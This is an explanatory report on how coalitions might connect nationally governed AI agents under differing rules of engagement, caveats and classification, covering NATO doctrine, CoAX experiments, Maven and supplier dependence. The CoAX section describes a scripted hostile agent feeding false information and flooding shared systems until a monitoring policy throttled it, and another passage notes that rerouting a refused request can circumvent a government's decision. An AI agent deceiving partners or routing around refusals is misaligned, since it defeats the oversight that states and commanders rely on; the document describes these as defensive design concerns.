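# Coalition command and control with national AI systems under different rules of engagement and classification

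## How coalitions command forces and where AI systems enter

Coalition command and control is the direction of military forces that belong to several states. NATO defines command and control as the authority, responsibilities and activities of commanders in directing and coordinating forces and in carrying out orders. *Multinational Multi-Domain Command and Control Interoperability* (2024), a study by the Multinational Capability Development Campaign (MCDC), adopts the same definition. The US Joint Staff leads MCDC, and twenty states and organisations contributed to the study. The definition fits a single army, where one line of command runs from the government to the soldier. In a coalition, each state that contributes forces keeps its own line of command, called the national chain, as well as its own law, secrecy rules and orders on the use of force.

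Armed forces now use AI systems to sort sensor data, track ships and vehicles, and suggest what to do about them. Allies are starting to connect these systems to shared command software, and NATO has bought one such product, the Maven Smart System, for its operational headquarters. Much like a warship, an AI system that a state brings to a coalition is useful to all members but still governed by that state. No publicly described system in service connects several states' AI systems while keeping all of their national rules intact. The evidence on how one might work comes from current doctrine, experiments, older operations and argument.

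### Levels of command

A state that sends a frigate to a coalition keeps full command of it. NATO's capstone doctrine, *Allied Joint Doctrine* (2022), defines full command as the authority to give orders on every aspect of operations and administration, and says it exists only within a state's own armed services. No NATO or coalition commander has full command over forces from other states. Commanders instead receive narrower authority over those forces, which NATO divides into levels according to what each level allows them to do.

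| Level of authority | What the holder may do | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Full command | Give orders on all operational and administrative matters | Exists only within national services |
| Operational command | Assign missions, deploy units, reassign forces, delegate lower levels of authority | Does not include administration |
| Operational control | Direct forces towards specific missions or tasks and deploy the units | Usually holds for a set function, period or place; does not allow splitting a unit for separate use |
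| Tactical command | Assign tasks to forces | Serves a mission that a higher authority has set |
| Tactical control | Direct movements and manoeuvres in detail, usually on the spot | Covers what the assigned task needs |

Suppose a coalition commander has operational control of a patrol ship assigned to guard a stretch of water. The commander can send the ship to either end of that stretch. Under NATO's definition, the commander cannot detach the ship's boarding team for use elsewhere and has no authority over the crew's personnel matters. The state that owns the ship's supplies also keeps control of them unless it has agreed otherwise.

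Such a grant is made through a formal transfer of authority. Under NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for the Conduct of Operations* (2025), the North Atlantic Council, in which the member governments decide by consensus, first approves a plan and issues an execution directive. The headquarters of the Supreme Allied Commander Europe, NATO's strategic-level commander for operations, then sends an activation order. The states release the forces they have promised and transfer them to that commander, in an assembly area or at the port or airfield where the forces embark. Until then, each state controls its own forces. States usually grant operational command, operational control or both. The Supreme Allied Commander passes parts of this authority to subordinate commanders, who cannot hand on more than they received.

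Each state sets conditions on the authority over its forces that it transfers to the coalition, such as limits on function, time and place, and it keeps full command of its people, including for discipline. National chains of command often keep operating alongside the coalition's. NATO warns commanders that political will fluctuates during an operation and that governments may respond by adding restrictions or cancelling a deployment.

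All this is in tension with unity of command, the principle that one commander should direct all the forces pursuing an objective. NATO keeps the principle but qualifies it. Command relationships have to acknowledge the constraints that states place on their contributions, orders to particular units are subject to national limits, and differences that can't be resolved at lower levels may have to go to the strategic level. This is workable when a dispute can wait a day, but much less so when it has to be settled within the hour.

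These rules are NATO's, and a looser coalition has no North Atlantic Council to start the sequence. But such a coalition can use NATO's vocabulary well enough. The British government's guidance page for *Allied Joint Doctrine for the Conduct of Operations (AJP-3)* recommends the doctrine as a useful framework for a coalition of partners too.

### Rules of engagement, caveats and secrecy

Rules of engagement are orders stating when, where and how forces may use force. In NATO operations they also regulate acts short of force that another party might see as provocative. The North Atlantic Council authorises them, and a commander at any level who finds them inadequate for a task can request a change through the chain of command. The rules do not limit the right of self-defence, but states understand that right differently. Some states do not allow their forces to use deadly force to protect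 property, such as a cable they are guarding.

A caveat is a restriction that a state places on what its forces may do in a coalition, because of domestic law, international obligations or policy. NATO accepts that states will issue caveats and asks mainly for early notice, because a commander who learns of one late may already have built a plan around the unit it affects. States also put caveats on information. For example, a state may let partners use a report to warn ships but not to choose targets.

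Two further properties of that report, its secrecy level and its releasability, determine who can read it. The secrecy level reflects how much damage disclosure would do and determines what clearance a reader needs. Releasability is the list of states allowed to see the report. For example, a report can be secret and releasable to two allies, while an officer from a third ally with an equally high clearance may not open it. A machine-readable confidentiality label can carry both properties along with the document. The distinction also affects how coalitions set up their networks. In the arrangement MCDC sketches for a future coalition, each state brings its own network for secret, releasable information, and the states join these networks for one operation on the basis of "negotiated risk and trust".

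### The targeting cycle

Coalitions use a targeting cycle to choose what to act against and by what means. NATO uses "target" for any area, structure, object, person or group that forces can use a lethal or non-lethal capability against, and "engagement" includes action meant only to deter.

The cycle in NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for Joint Targeting* (2021) has six phases. First, the commander sets objectives within categories of target that the North Atlantic Council has approved. Staff then identify and locate possible targets, describe what they do, and check that acting against them would serve the objectives and be lawful. In the third phase, staff work out which lawful means would have the desired effect and what else those means might damage. The commander then approves a prioritized list and assigns the targets to subordinate headquarters, which plan the missions in detail and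 execute them in the fifth phase. The last phase is an assessment of whether the action had its effect and should be repeated.

The full cycle suits targets that planners know about in advance. For unexpected targets, NATO uses "dynamic targeting", which takes place within the current operating period, usually 24 hours. Staff still have to develop, validate and prioritise the target, but they have far less time and often have to divert a ship or aircraft from another job.

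States exercise control at several points in the targeting cycle. A state may authorise its representative at the coalition headquarters to approve targets up to a certain level of expected civilian harm. The representative refers anything above that level to the capital, and can also veto the state's part in a particular action. Officers have long called the holder of this veto the red card holder. NATO kept the veto in the 2021 edition of its targeting doctrine but removed the term.

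A single check at coalition level could not easily replace these national checks, because the allies do not fully agree on their shared doctrine. The United States attached ten reservations to the 2021 doctrine. One rejects the presumption that, in case of doubt, an object normally dedicated to civilian purposes is not contributing to military action. Two allied officers applying the same doctrine to the same evidence can therefore lawfully reach different conclusions about an object.

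### Orchestrators and national agents

An AI agent is a program that is given a goal and works towards it in several steps, calling on other software. Agents are now often built around a large language model. Companies have begun to run groups of agents under a coordinating layer. Adimulam, Gupta and Kumar (2026) describe one such design in *The Orchestration of Multi-Agent Systems*. All three work for a vendor, Skan AI, and the paper is mainly a blueprint, but it shows clearly what a company takes for granted.

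In the running example, a planning unit at a lender splits a loan application into data extraction, risk assessment, compliance review and fraud screening, and gives each part to a specialised agent. A policy unit attaches the lending regulations and the lender's own risk limits to the work. Other parts of the layer store every agent's state and activity log, check results before the rest of the system can use them, rerun failed steps and restore earlier checkpoints. The layer also supervises the messages that agents send directly to one another.

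All these functions depend on having one owner. The lender writes each agent's instructions, reads each log and replaces any agent that performs badly. Adimulam and colleagues say orchestration exists partly to prevent agents from acting autonomously in ways that diverge from the system's objectives. They mention products that link agents across companies, but in the architecture they describe, a single policy unit sets the constraints for all agents.

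The orchestrator is the AI system at coalition level that splits a task, sends the parts to national agents and combines what they return. A national agent is an AI system governed by one state. It takes requests from the orchestrator but follows its own state's orders. It may refuse a request because national law or a caveat rules out the task. It may also withhold the reason, which can be secret or releasable to only some partners. Its state may withdraw it during an operation, just as it may withdraw a battalion.

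The engineering differs more than the shared vocabulary suggests. Without access to a national agent's logs, the orchestrator may have no way to tell a deliberate silence from a slow approval or a broken link. It cannot rerun the agent from an earlier checkpoint, and the same request may get a different answer tomorrow because the state may have changed the agent's instructions overnight without telling anyone. Fault recovery also needs more care. Treating a refusal as an error and sending the same request by another route is appropriate at a lender, but in a coalition it may circumvent a government's decision.

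An orchestrator probably has no place in the table of command levels. NATO wrote those definitions for commanders, units and organisations, and none of the definitions mentions software. The nearest fit is coordinating authority, a weaker power that NATO grants to someone who has to align the activities of several forces or organisations. The holder can require them to consult but cannot compel them to agree, and refers the matter to a higher authority if discussion fails. The comparison is limited because a human coordinator can persuade, and is personally accountable for how he or she used the position.

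NATO's current digital policy is at least compatible with this picture. In the *Alliance Digital Strategy*, dated January 2026, the allies aim to speed up the use of AI in NATO's digital services and to build shared data spaces that preserve each state's sovereignty over its data. The strategy is advisory for member states acting on their own, but mandatory once they join a federated network (one made up of separately owned networks) for a NATO-led operation. NATO can therefore require common standards for the connection, while the states keep sovereignty, autonomy and accountability for the data. The strategy does not settle how far an orchestrator may rely on a national agent whose workings it cannot inspect.

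### The cable example

The difficulties are easier to follow in a single case. The one below is invented, and so are all its figures.

States A, B and C jointly guard an undersea cable, and each has connected a national agent to a coalition orchestrator. A cargo ship that may be dragging its anchor will reach the cable in 40 minutes. All three agents report on it. The only patrol ship near enough to intervene belongs to C and needs 10 minutes to act (both times are invented). The coalition therefore has 30 minutes to gather and interpret the reports, decide what to do, and get an order to the patrol ship through everyone who must consent to it.

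Nothing marks the cargo ship as an enemy. Its anchor may be dragging by accident, without the crew noticing. The ship is on no target list, so the coalition would be using dynamic targeting, the hurried part of the targeting cycle. Even outside armed conflict, NATO doctrine requires a legal assessment under the applicable law before any targeting action. Possible responses range from a radio call to boarding or disabling the ship, and A, B and C may disagree about which are lawful.

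The example raises these questions:

- How do the three national agents connect to the orchestrator, and which state or organisation runs the software in the middle?
- What authority over the patrol ship has C transferred to the coalition commander, and does it extend to stopping a foreign merchant ship?
- Which responses do the coalition's rules of engagement and C's own caveats permit, and can software check them within the 30 invented minutes?
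- If A's report draws on a source that A will release to B but not to C, what can anyone tell the captain of C's patrol ship?
- What should the orchestrator report if A's agent finds that the anchor is dragging and B's agent finds that it is not, or if two reports that agree turn out to rest on the same sensor?
- Who in C has to approve the action, and what happens if that person has not answered when the 30 invented minutes run out?
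- How could the three states test the arrangement beforehand, including against an opponent who feeds false ship positions into it?
- If the patrol ship disables an innocent vessel, or stays put and the anchor cuts the cable, who answers for it, and to which state?

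## Choosing how national AI systems are connected

States A, B and C could connect their agents to the cable orchestrator in four ways. They could all use one platform. They could form a federation, in which each state runs its own system and the systems exchange requests and answers under common rules. They could add an overlay, a new layer of software on top of the command systems they already own. Or each state could keep its AI private and send the others only finished reports.

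| Arrangement | Who holds the data | Who can switch it off | What a state gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared platform | The body that runs the platform, on its own servers | That body; a state can only stop contributing | Physical control of what it has contributed, and its own choice of software |
| Federation | Each state, on its own systems | Each state for its own part; the operator of the common services for the links | Freedom to change its systems without regard to the common rules |
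| Overlay | The existing systems, with working copies in the overlay | The overlay's operator; the older systems keep running underneath | Details of its interfaces, and some independence from the overlay's supplier |
| Finished reports | Each state; partners receive conclusions | Each state, by ceasing to send | Detections that depend on combining raw data |

The table leaves out suppliers, although a company that withholds updates, a licence or access to a model might disrupt any of the four.

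Allied forces already exchange finished reports over Link 16, a secure military data link. *NATO's digital arsenal*, an essay from the think tank European Council on Foreign Relations (ECFR), explains the drawback. Link 16 carries friendly positions and "tracks", which are objects that a ship or radar battery has already identified. Each unit turns its own radar echoes into tracks before sharing them, and discards the echoes it cannot identify with confidence. If A's radar and B's radar each pick up a faint trace of the same boat, neither trace is shared, so no one can combine them. Newer command systems, such as Ukraine's Delta, take in the raw data for this reason. This requires states to share more, and the other three arrangements differ in how much they must share.

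### The Coalition Agents Experiment

The Coalition Agents Experiment (CoAX), which began in February 2000, tested a federation two decades before people proposed building one from language models. DARPA, the US defence research agency, sponsored most of the work, and Britain's Ministry of Defence paid for the British part. *Coalition Agents Experiment*, by Allsopp, Beautement and colleagues, describes a scenario in which a United Nations force tries to keep two fictional African states, Gao and Agadez, from fighting over a territory called Binni. The United States, Britain and Gao all belong to the force, and each brings software.

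The researchers sorted the agents into domains, with one for each state, one for the coalition headquarters, and others for shared functions such as weather. Each domain consisted of a manager program and the agents registered with it, and a "matchmaker" agent kept a list of available services. The domains ran on the CoABS Grid, software that let agents find one another and exchange messages. An agent could join or leave without anyone reconfiguring the network.

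A second system, KAoS, governed the agents' actions through explicit rules, called policies. A policy might require encryption for every message within the air headquarters, or forbid an agent from belonging to the US and British domains at once. An administrator set the policies with a separate tool, the domain manager checked them for conflicts, and KAoS enforced them outside the agents' own code. A policy could therefore bind an agent that was faulty, malicious or had no information about the policy, and the administrator could change the policy without rewriting the agent. This suits a coalition well, since partners will rarely let one another inspect their software. However, an agent that complies with every policy can still send a false report.

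The test of this was Gao, the host nation, which its partners distrusted. In the story, Gao feeds the coalition false information to shift a planned air strike to the west. The coalition detects the deception, though Allsopp and colleagues do not explain how. Gao's agent then flooded the coalition's systems with work to deprive the other agents of computing power. A monitoring program detected the excessive use and triggered a policy change, and the agent's software environment cut the agent's share of resources. An operator could reduce that share further by hand.

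The defence worked because Gao's agent ran in an environment its partners controlled. A state today would probably insist on running its agent on its own machines. If so, the coalition could block or slow the agent's messages but not throttle the agent itself. This is an inference from the design, which CoAX did not test.

The experiment also joined two real military programs. Britain's Master Battle Planner (MBP) plans air operations on a map, and the US Air Force's CAMPS schedules cargo flights. Programmers wrapped MBP in code that let it exchange messages, and an intermediate agent requested flight schedules from CAMPS and translated them for display in MBP. Allsopp and colleagues report that this was the first time the two stand-alone systems had worked together.

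The translation was only partial because the two programs define a mission differently, which converting the file format cannot fix. In CAMPS, a mission is any collection of flights, each a single journey by a single aircraft. In MBP, a mission may involve several aircraft but has to return to its starting point. A cargo plane that leaves Cyprus, unloads in Binni and ends the day elsewhere is an ordinary CAMPS mission, but it has no fully valid equivalent in MBP, which could at best show part of it or draw it on the map.

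The last demonstration took place in October 2002 at the US naval college in Newport, Rhode Island, with about 20 organisations and more than 60 agents. *Dynamic Agent Systems in the CoAX Binni 2002 Experiment*, by Wark, Zschorn and colleagues, describes the Australian part, which comes closest to the national agent of the cable example. In the scenario, submarines damage an Australian ship, and its agents plan the evacuation of the wounded using coalition helicopters. The agents worked on their own inside the Australian domain, but messages between it and the coalition domains passed through a screen on which the ship's commander could accept, reject or modify what the Australian agents had written.

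A staged demonstration can show that the parts connect and that a mechanism such as the resource limit works at least once. The CoAX researchers wrote the story, chose Gao's method of attack and knew which agent would misbehave. Their demonstrations could not show how often the defences would fail against unscripted attacks, or whether commanders made better decisions with the agents than without them. Allsopp and colleagues concluded that the demonstrations corroborated their hypotheses, a stronger conclusion than staged demonstrations support, but they also listed partners joining and leaving unpredictably as a problem only partly addressed. A neutral state joined the coalition mid-operation in the 2002 demonstration, but this was scripted. Separate experiments provided one of the few measurements, finding that the Grid could hold up to 10,000 agents without significantly slowing the directory.

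### Maven Smart System NATO

NATO has since put a shared platform into service. Its communications agency bought the Maven Smart System from Palantir, an American software company, on 25 March 2025, six months after defining the requirement, according to Exame's *Palantir diz que não pode desligar IA que desenvolveu* (2026). The software combines intelligence from many sources into one picture and helps staff plan. NATO Joint Warfare Centre's *NATO Maven Smart System Achieves Full Technical Operational Capability* (2026) reports that the system reached full technical operational capability on 22 June 2026. The communications agency confirmed that it met all the requirements of Allied Command Operations, the NATO command that conducts operations, and a separate board cleared it for NATO's classified network.

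These findings come from NATO, the buyer. They show that the software runs and that NATO may use it, including on real missions, but not that every headquarters has it. NATO describes the milestone as opening the way to extend it to subordinate headquarters. The published evidence on performance is thin. NATO reports that Maven automated scripting and the opposing forces' responses at the exercise Steadfast Deterrence in 2026. This is useful to the people who run an exercise, but it is little evidence of how well Maven would help direct a coalition.

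The other published figures count activity and don't show whether anyone made a faster or better decision. In SIGNAL Media's *NATO’s ‘Digital Lethality Branch’ Breaks Records in Drive for Alliance-Wide Interoperability*, Task Force Maven, the small NATO team behind the system, reports more than 10,000 users. The team deployed more than 50 applications in 2025, according to its director, cited in Rozouvan's *Maven Smart System achieves full operating capability with NATO*.

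These accounts also don't describe Maven sending tasks to AI systems that member states govern. NATO says the platform supports any AI model, including those of the French company Mistral and the American company Meta. But a French model inside NATO's software is still NATO's tool, and the French government doesn't control it as it would a French national agent.

The director, Colonel Arnel David, told SIGNAL Media that NATO owns all the data, keeps them on its own servers and controls every software update, which he calls full sovereignty. That sovereignty belongs to NATO as an organisation, however, and a state that contributes a satellite image relies on NATO to honour the conditions attached. NATO can partly automate compliance with those conditions. The task force's head of AI, Lieutenant Colonel Ash Lubecke, described tagging an image as not for targeting so that it never appears in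 the software's targeting functions.

It is harder to establish who could switch Maven off. Louis Mosley, Palantir's head for the UK and Europe, said in October 2026 that neither the company nor the US government could shut it down remotely. Exame points out that this is the vendor's assurance and that no independent technical finding supports it. TVN24's *Obawy o system NATO. Producent zapewnia* reports that Mosley also said customers decide whether Palantir staff work on the system, and that it can run without them. Germany and France have not adopted Maven for their own forces. In April the head of Germany's military cyber command ruled out buying it because he found it unthinkable for a private company's employees to have access to a national military database.

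### Next Generation Targeting and HexaForce

NATO is also working on a federation. NATO Allied Command Transformation, the command responsible for future capabilities, describes its Next Generation Targeting project as a framework that will integrate national systems through interchangeable AI and data-management components, alongside existing command systems. The project aims to cut the time between receiving information and making a decision by more than 50%, and to reduce 10,000 potential targets to a prioritised list of 1,000. The command does not give a starting figure for the decision time or an error rate for the 9,000 targets that would be left off the list.

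The project was due to take part in three experiments in June, September and October 2026. At a demonstration in Latvia at the end of October, more than 30 countries and 100 companies tried out sensors, command systems and AI tools together. IBTimes UK's *NATO Is Testing AI To Speed up Targeting* reports that NATO calls the work experimentation rather than procurement. The article repeats the 50% objective but gives no result to compare with it.

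In a recent trial in Romania, US and allied personnel took four days to combine data from three radars by different manufacturers into a single national air picture, without modifying the radars, according to UA.News' *NATO develops data network for striking targets on eastern flank*. The trial is part of a wider plan for a common data layer in which each country keeps ownership and control of the data it provides. It shows that raw or lightly processed data from different sensors can be combined quickly, at least within one country's air picture. A radar trial cannot show, however, whether several governments would keep such a feed open in a crisis.

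In practice, the four arrangements overlap. When the US Army's commander in Europe presented the eastern-flank plan a year earlier, he named Maven as its data-sharing system, according to Defense News' *Army Europe chief unveils NATO eastern flank defense plan* (2025). States in a federation may therefore own their data but still depend on one platform to exchange it.

Patrick Moreau, a vice-president at the French company Thales, told Defense News in September 2026 that the company's HexaForce overlay plugs into the command systems a state already has and lets the state choose its own language model. HexaForce can run across several command posts, so no single data centre is essential. It proposes courses of action, an operator picks one, and the software sends the mission to the units. Moreau said it takes no automated action.

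Nearly everything public about HexaForce comes from Thales, its maker. Thales tried it at a NATO interoperability exercise in Poland in June 2026 and says the French Army has a first version. Thales and users set a goal of 1,000 planned target missions a day, ten times the present rate. Moreau described sales talks with several NATO countries as "quite advanced".

Any overlay has to solve the problem CoAX had with its two air planners. According to Shephard Media's *NATO looks for answers to overcome standards hurdles and improve procurement*, NATO used the Latvian event to test AI for connecting dissimilar command systems that lack common standards. Converting formats with a language model will probably take less work than it did with the hand-written translators of 2001. But if the receiving system has no concept for what the sender means, the model must either report the gap or invent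 something. An invented return flight would look normal on the map.

### Dependence on suppliers

ECFR argues that whoever defines the common standards will control how allies operate and upgrade their forces. One example is new US software for operating drones. It is nominally open source, but the US Air Force manages its updates and distribution, and developers at two European drone manufacturers told ECFR that they cannot see substantial parts of the code. Another example is the Storm Shadow cruise missile, which Britain and France gave to Ukraine. Ukraine could not at first fire it at targets inside Russia because the mission-planning software and data fell under US arms-export rules and needed Washington's approval.

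The drone example is weaker because the manufacturers have a commercial interest and the software is not a command system. The missile case is hard to dismiss because a government used its control of software and data to limit which targets two allies' weapon could hit, without needing a remote switch. Even if Mosley's assurance about Maven is entirely true, it does not rule out that kind of control.

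ECFR proposes opening the source code to all participating governments and having an independent multinational authority certify and distribute it, much as the Linux Foundation looks after the core of Linux. If Washington refuses, ECFR says Europe and its closest partners should build their own architecture, which it admits would be expensive. Open code would let C's engineers check what the orchestrator does with C's data. It would not have lifted the restriction on the missile, which covered American data as well as software.

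Admiral Pierre Vandier, who leads Allied Command Transformation, told Politico, as relayed by ERR's *NATO tippjuht*, that to his knowledge Palantir has no real competitor today, and that Europeans must show they can deliver something relevant within months or years, not a decade. Germany recently chose the French company ChapsVision over Palantir, which shows that alternatives exist for some purposes, but not that another company could supply the whole alliance now. To reduce dependence, Vandier wants to make companies build interoperable systems so that states can change or rotate suppliers. He also points out that Europe makes few of the chips it relies on, a dependence that software standards will not remove.

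The case for speed rests on the slow progress of NATO's effort to federate national networks. Lubecke told SIGNAL Media that this effort grew out of problems in Afghanistan and has made hard, incremental progress for a decade, while his team delivers changes in days or weeks. The Atlantic Council's *Fusion on paper or in practice?* agrees that the allies have capable sensors but are weak in speed, integration and trust. It nonetheless recommends shared cloud processing in which each ally keeps ownership of its data, so it does not treat the need for speed as a reason to centralise collection.

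Lubecke's comparison is about software delivery, and he speaks for the programme that benefits from it. Decisions may be slow for other reasons. In the cable example, the coalition has 30 minutes (an invented figure). A better platform could save the cable if combining the reports takes most of that time, but it would make little difference if the time goes on finding the official in C who must consent. Buying what works now, rather than waiting for standards that may come too late, still seems defensible to me, but only if a state can later leave, so the exit terms deserve as much scrutiny as the features.

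### Two American decisions in 2026

Two disputes involving the American company Anthropic show how quickly access to an AI model can change. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered it to suspend exports of its Mythos and Fable models to all destinations and all foreign nationals, with no exception for allies. According to The Straits Times' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), the stated fear was that military intelligence in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models. Anthropic could not block only foreigners at short notice, so it disabled both models for everyone, according to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models*.

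The restrictions directly affected allied governments. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) reports that Anthropic offered the European Union access to Mythos in early June, and that the EU lost that access within days. A partial release on 26 June went only to American organisations. The department lifted the restrictions at the end of the month, and Fable was available worldwide on 1 July. None of these accounts reports that an allied military command system lost a model it was using.

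The order's effect on a coalition therefore has to be inferred. If A's agent depended on a model hosted by an American company, a similar order could shut it down overnight, while B's and C's agents kept working. If all three agents relied on that model, or worked on one platform that did, the coalition would lose all three reports at once. Federation protects against this only when the states also choose different suppliers. A model stored on a state's own servers would be harder to withdraw, though the state might still lose updates.

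The other dispute was about limits on use. Anthropic refused contract terms that would let the Pentagon use its models for all lawful purposes, and insisted on excluding mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. On 4 March the Pentagon notified the company that it had been labelled a supply-chain risk. The Pentagon planned to stop using Anthropic's products within six months. A US appeals court upheld the label in September, with one judge dissenting (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*).

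Rosen (2026) says in *The Pentagon-Anthropic dispute reflects governance failures* that the label may cause legal and financial trouble for NATO and Five Eyes partners that have built Anthropic's models into shared platforms (the Five Eyes are the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand). Rosen also calls Palantir the main route by which those models reach Britain's Ministry of Defence. Resilience Media, by contrast, described the British position as exploratory, with no publicly announced integration of such models. British exposure is therefore plausible, but its extent is unclear. NATO's announcement about its own Maven does not mention Anthropic.

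A supplier's limits on use could also act as an extra caveat inside a coalition, even though no government issued it. If the company behind C's model forbids a task that C's law and orders permit, C's agent will decline the task, and the orchestrator may mistake this for a decision by C. This too is an inference. States may not know one another's contract terms. For example, when France agreed a military deal with Mistral, Resilience Media could not establish whether the company had set any such limits.

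The Pentagon's break with Anthropic offers some evidence on Vandier's remedy of changing suppliers. By September 2026, the department's chief technology officer said 90% of its classified AI workload had moved off Anthropic (Constantin, 2026, *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher*). If the official is right, a very large customer can replace most of its use of a model in about six months. Replacing the underlying platform and its connections to other systems is likely to take longer.

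## Recording who may authorise what

Even when the agents of A, B and C can exchange messages, the orchestrator has no information about which requests each state will accept. The coalition first needs a register of every ship, sensor and AI system a state has connected, listing the control the state has lent, the caveats it has attached and the person who can consent or refuse. MCDC treats this as part of interoperability, which it describes as including working together in "exercising authorities" as well as running operations.

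NATO has kept a simpler record of this kind since at least its operations in Bosnia. According to *NATO at War*, a 2009 conference paper by Auerswald and Saideman, states normally notify the alliance of their official restrictions, and commanders have turned these into "caveat spreadsheets" and planned around them. A spreadsheet is enough for a staff officer who can telephone a colleague about an unclear entry, but software needs more of the arrangement written down, including how to interpret a lack of reply.

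### An entry for C's patrol ship

The entry below covers the patrol ship in the cable example, and all its details are invented. The fields are based on NATO's command levels and the problems that caveats caused in Afghanistan. They are a suggestion, not an existing military format.

| Field | Entry (all invented) |
|---|---|
| Asset and owner | Patrol ship, State C |
| Control lent | Operational control to the coalition's maritime commander, for guarding the cable, inside the guard zone, until 30 June |
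| Control kept by C | Full command; the boarding team stays with the ship |
| Declared caveats | No boarding or disabling of a foreign merchant ship without C's consent; no joint tasks with State D |
| Exceptions | Rescue of people in danger at sea |
| Who can consent | Duty officer at C's naval headquarters, or a deputy after 5 minutes without an answer |
| Who can refuse | C's red card holder at the coalition headquarters |
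| Usual time to answer | 10 minutes by day, 25 at night |
| Meaning of silence | No consent |
| What C's agent may do alone | Report the ship's position and readiness, and propose a route; it may not accept a task |
| How to stop an action | Codeword by radio to the captain; last tested on 3 May |
| Who may read this entry | A and B, except that only A may read the caveat about D |
| Last confirmed by C | 1 June; lapses after 14 days |

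Consent and refusal need separate fields because different people may hold the two powers. In Afghanistan the red card holder, usually a state's senior officer on the spot, could refuse a task but often had to call home before accepting one. The record also needs the time each person takes to answer, which matters as much as their name. At night C's answer would take 25 of the coalition's 30 minutes (both figures invented), so the orchestrator would have to ask for consent before it finished combining the reports.

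For a sensor, the caveats mostly concern what partners do with the information. Germany's parliament barred its forces in Afghanistan from Operation Enduring Freedom, the American-led counter-terrorism mission that ran alongside NATO's. Auerswald and Saideman report that Germany therefore could not distribute pictures from its reconnaissance aircraft if someone might use them for counter-terrorism. The largest contributors to the NATO force took part in both missions, so the pictures might reach only part of the force, or nobody. A register entry for such an aircraft has to include a recipient's other missions as well as its nationality. An entry for an AI system also needs the model's version and any limits its supplier sets.

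### Caveats in Afghanistan

The best public evidence on caveats comes from two political scientists, Stephen Saideman and David Auerswald, who studied the International Security Assistance Force (ISAF), the NATO-led force in Afghanistan. *Comparing Caveats* puts the number of known caveats at between 50 and 80, based on statements by two senior NATO generals in 2006 and 2008. Nobody knows how many unstated ones there were. The article draws on about 85 interviews with officials and officers, and their later book, *NATO in Afghanistan* (2014), draws on more than 250. Many states classify their rules of engagement, so the researchers often describe a caveat without naming the state that imposed it, which makes those cases hard to check.

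The most visible caveats were geographic. The book's opening chapter, also called *NATO at War* (2014), describes a 2006 riot in the north-western city of Meymana, in which a Norwegian team came under attack and called for help. ISAF had troops nearby, most of them German, but their governments did not let them leave their assigned areas. Britain, whose forces were then moving into the far south, eventually sent a relief force. A senior American general called the episode "a near thing".

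Other caveats restricted how troops fought and with whom. Germany opted out of offensive operations until 2009. At least one state would not let its troops serve beside those of a historical rival, and another apparently refused to carry Afghans, even wounded ones, in its helicopters. Some states forbade commanders to split a battalion into smaller units.

Saideman and Auerswald attribute caveats mainly to how a state is governed. In a coalition government, several parties have to approve a deployment, and the reluctant ones can demand conditions. Among states with at least 500 troops in Afghanistan, they count eight with coalition governments, and all but Denmark imposed significant caveats. A president or a single party governed the other eight. Three of these had loose caveats, two had tight ones, Australia had a mixture, and Canada and France loosened theirs over time. The explanation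 is plausible, but the sample is small and the researchers rated the caveats themselves. They also count Turkey among the coalition governments, although their own table lists it as having a majority government from 2002, before the period they study.

They found that when one person decides, that person's experience matters most. General Ray Henault, who led Canada's armed forces after a scandal in which Canadian soldiers had beaten a Somali prisoner to death, required officers in Afghanistan to ask Ottawa before any risky operation. General Rick Hillier, who had found tight restrictions in the Balkans frustrating, replaced him in 2005 and let commanders act first and explain later, which changed what the coalition could ask of Canada.

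States were less open about their unofficial caveats. Some were unwritten instructions from the capital. Others, which officers called "soft caveats", were limits that units set themselves because they feared a political backlash at home. Allies might learn of an unofficial caveat only when events made it relevant. Saideman and Auerswald think this may have happened in Kosovo in 2008, during violence in the city of Mitrovica. They don't name the states or the tasks refused, so the evidence shows that undeclared caveats existed but not how often they stopped an operation. German officers disputed the word itself, denying that they had caveats but acknowledging that their troops faced restrictions.

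### What a planner would miss

An orchestrator that planned only from the list of declared caveats would assume that any task not on the list was permitted. It would also miss delays in getting approval, which the list doesn't record. In 2004 Canadian officials sometimes took 24 hours or more to answer their general in Kabul, who occasionally had to find other troops in the meantime. According to several Canadian officers, a French training team and the Afghan unit it advised arrived about a day late after a large prison break in 2008 because the team needed permission from Paris. Neither government had forbidden the task, so the orchestrator would have counted both units as available.

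Some declarations were also too vague to plan with. At the 2006 Riga summit, states with geographic caveats agreed that NATO could use their forces anywhere in Afghanistan "in extremis". Nobody defined the phrase, so commanders still could not include those forces in a plan. Other declarations went out of date. Germany's defence minister lifted some limits on offensive operations in spring 2009, and members of the parliament's defence committee were surprised to learn of it in July. A register compiled from public German statements that June would have included a restriction that no longer applied.

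Optimisation can cause a less obvious error. Software that selects the fastest available unit will keep choosing states with few caveats and short approval times, as Hillier did when he commanded ISAF and often used more flexible contingents than Canada's. If the tasks are dangerous, those states will take most of the casualties. *NATO at War* reports that by the end of 2009 Denmark, with loose caveats, had lost 30 soldiers in action from a contingent of about 750, while Germany had lost 29 from one of more than 4,200. Danish and German troops served in different places, so caveats do not explain the whole gap, but caveats were one way governments had kept their troops out of the dangerous places. A coalition may therefore want to limit how often the orchestrator can choose the same state.

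Human commanders filled some of the gaps from memory, since many had worked with the same allied officers on earlier missions. An orchestrator would have the register and a log of past answers. It should at least use three values for each task: allowed, forbidden and "ask", with "ask" as the default for a blank. It could try to infer hidden caveats from the log, which would improve its plans. But this would create a file on every ally's reluctance, which would embarrass the allies and be very useful to an enemy. It seems safer to show each state its own refusals and invite it to correct its entry.

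### When a human must decide

The register must also record what each state's AI systems may do without a human, and national policies are a poor source because their wording is too general. The main American policy, Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 on autonomy in weapon systems, was last updated in January 2023, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* reports that a presidential memorandum in June 2026 ordered an update within 90 days and annual reviews after that. The deadline fell in early September, but the 2023 text still appears to be the latest public version.

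That text requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It also requires testing, senior review and a way for humans to intervene if a weapon behaves in unintended ways, but it does not require a human to approve each target. Michael Horowitz, the Pentagon official who presented the 2023 version, told Breaking Defense that it prohibits no particular weapon system.

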